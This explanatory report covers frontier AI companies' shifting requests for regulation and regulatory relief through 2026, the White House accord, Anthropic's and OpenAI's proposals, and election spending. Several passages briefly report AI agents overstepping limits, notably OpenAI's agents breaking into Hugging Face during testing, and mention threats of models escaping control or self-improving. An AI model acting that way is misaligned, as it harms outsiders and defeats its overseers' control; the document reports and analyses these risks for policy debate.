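# AI companies between regulation and self-policing: asking for rules, seeking relief from rules, and whether company self-governance can replace government

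## What do AI companies ask of governments, and why is it disputed?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, build them. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on what these companies must do to keep their models safe. Several American states and the European Union have their own laws, and voluntary commitments (public promises that no statute requires) cover much of what those laws do not. Some of the companies have asked governments for more binding rules. They have also sought regulatory relief, meaning an exemption, waiver, delay, override or liability limit that frees a company from a rule that applies to it or soon will.

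In September 2026, AI companies asked Washington both for new rules and for relief from existing ones. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also wanted an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary controls and audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according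 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

OpenAI declared voluntary commitments insufficient, then signed a voluntary accord twenty days later. The two positions can be consistent, because the accord leaves room for Congress to write its measures into law, and a company that wants a statute can sign a promise while it waits. But a skeptic could conclude that OpenAI asked for a law when Congress was unlikely to pass one, and settled for a document without penalties.

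AI companies' requests to governments are fairly concrete. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules covering testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Anthropic had already asked in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Companies have also sought relief from rules. They lobbied Congress in June about the patchwork of state AI laws, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports. By October, they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). But they do not all want the same things.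 The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei requested a waiver, while Lehane said he saw no need for one for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety.

### The main actors

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants federal rules for only the few companies with the most powerful models, a reversal, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, for a company that had resisted regulation.
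- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked for mandatory testing and for the antitrust exemption.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory; its head, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a variation of Amodei's proposal, as Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed the accord, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke there of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
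- xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed too, and it had earlier sued over Colorado's AI law, a case that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.
- Smaller developers, such as Canada's Cohere, fear rules that their larger rivals write.
- The White House favours self-policing at the companies and has tried to override state AI laws by executive order.
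- Congress can pass a federal statute, including one that preempts (overrides) state laws on the same matter; Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law, and officials at both have doubted that AI companies need a special exemption, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sets out.
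- The states, with California, New York and Illinois in front, have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not.
- The European Union has the AI Act, under which a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations counts as a presumed systemic risk and brings its developer extra duties.

### Two questions that get confused

People who argue about what AI companies ask of governments tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the companies can be believed when they ask for rules. The second is whether self-policing, in which companies set, check and enforce their own rules without legal compulsion, could replace binding rules.

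Knowing why companies support a rule or sign a commitment tells us very little about whether it will work. Mandatory testing might prevent a disaster even if OpenAI wanted it purely to burden smaller rivals. And even if every executive who signed the accord meant it, their companies might still cut corners a year later under pressure from investors or a competitor's launch.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned companies' motives when he said that those seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption together are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. If he is right, that is a reason to read the companies' draft bills with suspicion, but it doesn't show whether a company's own controls will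 catch a model that misbehaves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discusses both motives and self-policing within a few paragraphs. He asks whether the industry should police itself, then points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is, in his view, winning the AI race. He seems aware that these are separate issues, since he is willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. The share sale matters for self-policing whether or not Amodei is sincere, because it gives the company a reason to relax its own rules.

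The Trump administration's FTC chairman, who said he was giving a personal opinion, distrusts AI companies when they ask for rules, while President Trump trusts the same companies to police themselves. This is an odd combination, but someone could hold both views. They might think, for instance, that customers and rivals discipline a company's products better than they discipline its lobbying. That claim needs its own argument, because distrust of the companies' lobbying doesn't show that they can police themselves.

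### From a company's own policy to a statute

Self-policing and government regulation are the ends of a range, and most of the live proposals sit somewhere in between.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's internal policy | The company | Its staff, or outsiders it invites in | Its own managers and board |
| Joint industry standards | Several companies together | Each company, or an auditor it hires | The group, at most by expelling a member |
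| Co-regulation | A private body or the government, under a statute | Private evaluators with legal recognition | The government, or the private body with powers from the statute |
| Statute with penalties | The legislature, often with an agency filling in detail | A regulator, or auditors who report to it | The regulator, prosecutors and courts |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is an internal policy that the company can rewrite. It requires extra safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The signatories of the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop joint standards. The accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor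 and no single testing method.

California adopted a form of co-regulation on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent third parties to evaluate and audit AI systems. The leading federal proposal for statutory regulation is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's strongest provision, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, or its internal use, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Other members of Congress have proposed fines, criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, and a right for hacking victims to sue. None of these federal proposals is law, and with a Democratic Congress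 and a Republican president, Crowell & Moring expects the scope and timing of any statute to stay uncertain.

Outside checking alone does not move an arrangement far along this range. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, could well see more than a government inspector would on a scheduled visit. But if the company chooses the evaluators and can end their access, a bad report has consequences only if the company, its customers or the press act on it. Existing laws still apply across the whole range, and former FTC chair Lina Khan has pointed out that AI is not exempt from them. Self-policing has therefore never freed companies from, say, liability for a defective product.

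There are real arguments for keeping rules mostly voluntary. A company can change its policy in days, and its engineers know the models better than any legislature does. Statutes can also become outdated. The EU's threshold counts only the computation used in training, but Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that developers now get much of a model's capability from computation during use, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. On Ansari's illustrative figures, a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation during use. A developer could then reach the same capability with a tenth of the training computation set by the EU's threshold. Cost is another concern. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports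 that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most.

Unlike a statute, which applies to every company within its jurisdiction, a voluntary body can bind only the companies that join. Its authority comes from its members' consent, and its heaviest sanction, expulsion, has no effect on a company that never joined. Six companies signed the White House Accord, which does not bind Cohere, a developer in China or a start-up founded next year. The members could pressure an outsider by jointly refusing to do business with it, but competition authorities scrutinize such refusals.

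### Why careful companies may still race

The outsider problem would matter less if companies lost nothing by holding back. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". An example from game theory shows how such a race can start even among companies that would all prefer to avoid it. Two companies each choose to be careful or to go fast. The numbers are invented, and each company prefers a higher number.

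| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

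Now suppose a regulator always imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast. Against a careful rival, a fast company gets 4 − 2 = 2 and a careful one gets 3. Against a fast rival, a fast company gets 1 − 2 = −1 and a careful one gets 0. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies get 3 and neither is penalized. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds itself, because the law raises its payoff from 1 to 3, provided the law also binds its rival.

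That proviso matters because if the penalty covers only A, B still goes fast, and A can do no better than be careful and get 0. Outside the scheme, A would get 1. So a voluntary body with serious penalties would give A a reason to leave as soon as one strong competitor stayed out. A national law has a milder form of the same problem with foreign developers, which is partly why Amodei's plan ends with international coordination.

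The example also depends on the penalty being certain. Going fast gains a company 1 in either column, so the expected penalty has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 imposed less than half the time would not deter it, so who checks compliance matters about as much as the size of the fine. And if the rule costs a careful company more than 1 in paperwork and delay, even a certain penalty of 2 fails to make care worthwhile. People who distrust government regulation can accept the example and still doubt that a real agency would reliably detect companies going fast and keep compliance costs low.

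A defender of self-policing can also dispute the numbers. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If customers punish recklessness, so that a lone fast company gets 2 instead of 4, a company's best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too, even without a regulator. Both going fast remains a stable outcome, because a company that turns careful alone still drops from 1 to 0. But the companies then mainly need assurance about each other, which audits or shared standards might provide. Repeated dealings help in a similar way if each company can see what the other is doing and retaliate later. Much of the disagreement about self-policing is over whether a company really gains by being the only one to go fast. Amodei now supports pacing, which suggests that he no longer expects competition on safety to be enough.

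Even a perfect agreement between A and B leaves out harm to outsiders, because that harm appears in neither company's payoff. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Suppose that the two companies could also agree to go even slower, which would give them 2.5 each and cut the harm to everyone else from 4 to 1. They would keep their current pace, because it gives them a joint 6 instead of 5. When harm to outsiders is included, the current pace yields 6 − 4 = 2 and the slower one yields 5 − 1 = 4, so the public would choose the slower pace. An agreement among companies could also be too slow for some outsiders, such as patients waiting for a cure that AI might speed up. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies should not write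 the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Where harm to outsiders is concerned, his objection holds even if every one of those companies is sincere.

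## How have the companies' positions on regulation changed since 2023?

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models in 2023, told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous, and called for mandatory national rules in 2026. Anthropic has mostly moved from supporting laws that make developers disclose their safety work toward supporting laws that let a government stop a model, although the bill it drafted in October 2026 was weaker than its June framework. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed most of the binding rules that came up for a decision.

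| Date | Company | Asked for or supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | OpenAI | A US agency to license the most capable models | "High-risk" status for general-purpose models in the draft EU AI Act |
| June 2023 | Google | Oversight by existing regulators, each in its own field | A single new AI agency |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Federal rules | California's SB 1047 |
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | A narrower SB 1047, then cautious support | Penalties before any harm had happened |
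| Summer 2024 | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Freedom to release open models | SB 1047 |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | One light federal framework | Government approval before release |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | California's SB 53 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory outside testing and a power to block models | Relying on disclosure alone |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules tied to capability | Relying on voluntary commitments alone |
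| October 2026 | Anthropic | A federal bill with suspensions ordered by a judge | Suspension by an agency acting alone |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for a federal law | Broad preemption, and a full pause |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Capability limits shared by all developers | A race with a single winner |

### Licenses in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above some level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted independent audits, as well as tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as copying itself out of its developer's control. When senators asked where the threshold might be, he suggested models that could help someone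 create new biological agents or that could manipulate people's beliefs.

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licensing the same month and wanted it to also cover the data centers that run such models. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some executives wanted regulation because it would create a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same accusation to the Financial Times that October. The FTC's chairman made the charge of regulatory capture in 2026, but critics had been making it since the companies first asked for rules.

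Five weeks after Altman's testimony, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its draft AI Act. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a category with heavy duties on documentation and human oversight. OpenAI had argued in a paper for EU officials that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave such models separate, lighter duties.

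OpenAI sent its paper to Brussels in September 2022, eight months before Altman testified in Washington. That gap makes it harder to conclude that the company was telling American and European officials different things. The two positions are also compatible in principle, since Altman wanted licenses for future models above a threshold and OpenAI was resisting duties on a model well below it. Altman's remarks later in May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days.

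### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the companies had to take positions on a bill that was likely to pass. California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. The bill was milder than the license Altman had proposed in that developers did not need permission to release a model.

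OpenAI opposed SB 1047 anyway. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and push engineers out of the state, and that Congress should handle risks related to national security. Meta, which let anyone download and modify its Llama models, objected that the bill would hold the original developer responsible for what other people did with altered copies. Google also raised objections. Andreessen Horowitz argued that start-ups would face arbitrary and shifting thresholds.

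Anthropic instead asked Wiener in July to drop the penalties that could apply before any harm had happened, and to judge a company's safety plan mainly by whether it failed. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, called it a tough call and said that California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

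OpenAI's argument for a federal law was respectable and matched what Altman had told the Senate. But no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so opposing SB 1047 on those grounds meant, in practice, choosing to have no law for the time being.

### The turn to lighter rules in 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework. Two years earlier he had proposed a license, a form of government approval.

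OpenAI attributed its change of position to competition with China, where the developer DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. But OpenAI also needed the new administration's goodwill on chips, energy and data centers, and the administration disliked AI regulation. The available evidence does not establish which reason mattered more. The Chinese advance did not force developers to change their positions, though, since Anthropic continued to ask for mandatory disclosure after DeepSeek's release.

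California tried again with SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and OpenAI's Lehane had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the bill a positive step. Lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz argued that such state bills might violate the Constitution's limits on regulating commerce between states.

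Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act, a similar law sponsored by assembly member Alex Bores, was less clear at first than its later account suggests. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists the act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. But when New York's legislature approved the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not taken an official position, and he expressed concern about the bill's breadth and its effect on smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

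In the summer of 2025, the companies split over the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### From disclosure to a power to block models

Fortune reported that by early 2026 Amodei was telling interviewers he was deeply uncomfortable with AI companies regulating themselves. In June, Anthropic published its framework for a federal law. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government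 could then block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Anthropic also wanted security standards to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), prompt reports of safety incidents, and safeguards against political favoritism in blocking decisions.

Amodei attributed the change to new evidence. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Disclosure laws, he argued, would provide the evidence for stricter rules. The decisive evidence for him was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". When Anthropic gave money to a pro-regulation group in July, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million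 to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

New evidence explains Anthropic's change in position better than it explains any other company's since 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic warned that governments had about eighteen months to act, so it had already signaled that it expected to want more regulation. The framework also offered little political reward when it came out in June. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and five months before the midterm elections, and Axios judged that the framework went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A commercial motive is harder to rule out, since the key evidence was a model that Anthropic built and sells, and critics have long accused the company of using regulation to hold back competitors.

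OpenAI's reversal in September is much harder to interpret. As late as June it wanted AI regulated only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Lehane's post of 9 September asked for mandatory national rules but also backed state bills that OpenAI had not endorsed before. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened between June and September, was certainly new evidence. But the politics had also changed, with voters turning against AI and OpenAI's employees angry about their president's political donations. Either a sincere or a tactical change of mind would have produced this post at about this time. Lehane's title, *The AI policy window is open*, suggests that political opportunity was at least part of the reason.

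In his September essay on pacing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that because laws take time, companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and neither company proposed waiting for Congress.

### Anthropic's draft bill

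On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. It would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay these evaluators. To suspend a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own, and the bill would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

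An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the June framework. Like the framework, the draft required testing, outside evaluation and a security program. But the framework let the government act on "unacceptable risks", while the draft let it act only if a catastrophe was imminent. The framework also listed four kinds of risk. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) counts only three in the draft, which omitted automated AI research as a ground for stopping a model. The magazine also objected that under the draft the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill a few people, or about AI-powered fraud.

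The evidence of danger had grown worse since June, so new evidence cannot explain this change. Anthropic may have wanted a bill that a Republican Congress might pass, or it may have been responding to its own experience of government power. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. After that, Anthropic might sincerely want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. It might also simply want to be hard to stop, and the draft's text is compatible with all of these motives.

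Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than anything other frontier developers had done, although he thought it was weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act.

### Money in the 2026 elections

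Political spending partly shows what the people behind these companies wanted, although the donors are not the companies themselves. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI rules in 2026.

Leading the Future wants a single, light federal standard. Its largest backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, and Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor tied to another $100 million. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

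Anthropic barred Public First from using its February donation to influence federal elections and put a similar restriction on its second $20 million in July, so none of the $40 million directly paid for election advertising. The February restriction became public only in April, when reporters asked about it for Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By then, many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, which made Public First look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was. Money for public education can still help an election effort indirectly, because it leaves the group free to spend other donations on campaigns. Those other donations include $1 million that Amodei personally gave to a Public First super PAC and $2.15 million that several Anthropic employees gave in a single quarter, according to Hindustan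 Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York and lost in June. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that the two sides spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million, about 42 percent, on his race. By the end of the campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener. Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.

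Beating Bores also had other drawbacks. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. On Election Day, two-thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. OpenAI's leaders might have wanted to be seen supporting regulation for both reasons, whatever they thought of its merits.

Meta also announced $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for a group working on state races elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, donated to both parties through ordinary corporate committees. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI networks together, but he has many political interests, so the total is weak evidence of his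 views on AI rules. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law on the most capable models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
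2. A government agency, or third parties that it authorizes, would test and audit models. Authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risks.
3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

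The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic began a trial version by itself, but with a wait of only 14 days rather than 60 to 90. The shorter wait is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma predicts for a company whose rivals are not bound. Amodei made a similar point about voluntary action in general, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

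The principles also reversed parts of the October draft. They made automated AI research a central concern again and dropped the requirement that a catastrophe be imminent. In October, Anthropic had proposed overriding some state rules, but Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. He cited the urgency of the situation. But between the two proposals there had also been a public backlash, and Democrats, who are more protective of state laws, had won an election. Again, the record doesn't show whether urgency or politics explains the change.

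Hours later, Altman and Brockman published a memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, because even a perfectly aligned system (one that pursues the goals its developers intend) could slip beyond human control. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

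The thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity is lower when a language model predicts text better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, perplexity is exp(−average of ln p) over a long text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

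Perplexity is precise but awkward to use in rules that bind several companies, because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character, but developers would still have to agree on the test text and let others check their figures. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The EU's threshold for training computation also misses those gains.

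The larger difference between the two texts is over who decides. Amodei wants a law enforced by an agency. Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role, and they did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a developer that exceeded one. Their position is very different from OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, and it seems inconsistent with the company's request for mandatory rules less than three months before the memo. The memo may be a stopgap until Congress acts, or OpenAI may be more comfortable with standards it helps to write.

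Some critics found Amodei's plan too weak, and others did not believe that Anthropic would fight for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Bullock, who had partly praised the October draft, now pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.

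## From which existing rules have AI companies sought relief?

AI companies have sought relief mainly from state AI laws. They have also asked governments to side with them on copyright, limit some lawsuits, delay parts of the EU's AI Act and waive federal regulations that slow the sale or use of AI. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The companies had more success elsewhere, with a weaker law in Colorado and a postponement in Europe.

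The public would get very different things from each kind of relief. A company that wants to replace a state audit with an equally strict federal one is mostly asking for uniformity, while one that wants the state audit removed without a replacement is asking for less regulation, even if it also calls that a national standard.

### State AI laws

In March 2025, companies told the White House what they wanted from its forthcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) complained of 781 state AI bills and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Participating companies would share information about their models and in return get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such a rule, OpenAI cited California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had already vetoed.

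*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most leading developers had already promised the Biden administration to do this kind of testing. So OpenAI was asking for relief from state law in exchange for cooperation it had already offered without asking for anything in return.

Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, but was more open to federal regulation of particular uses of AI. IBM asked for preemption too, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Anthropic focused more on federal testing and asked for strong roles for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws were enough, according to Calcalistech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to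 roll back regulations*.

Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei opposed it, arguing that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress should set a transparency standard instead. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing to try again to block state rules. Supporters of preemption later tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, but withdrew it after public opposition.

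President Trump instead issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president cannot cancel state laws. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would take an act of Congress.

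But the administration could influence states without the power to override them. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House had promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but that promise gives states little protection if the White House decides which laws are prudent.

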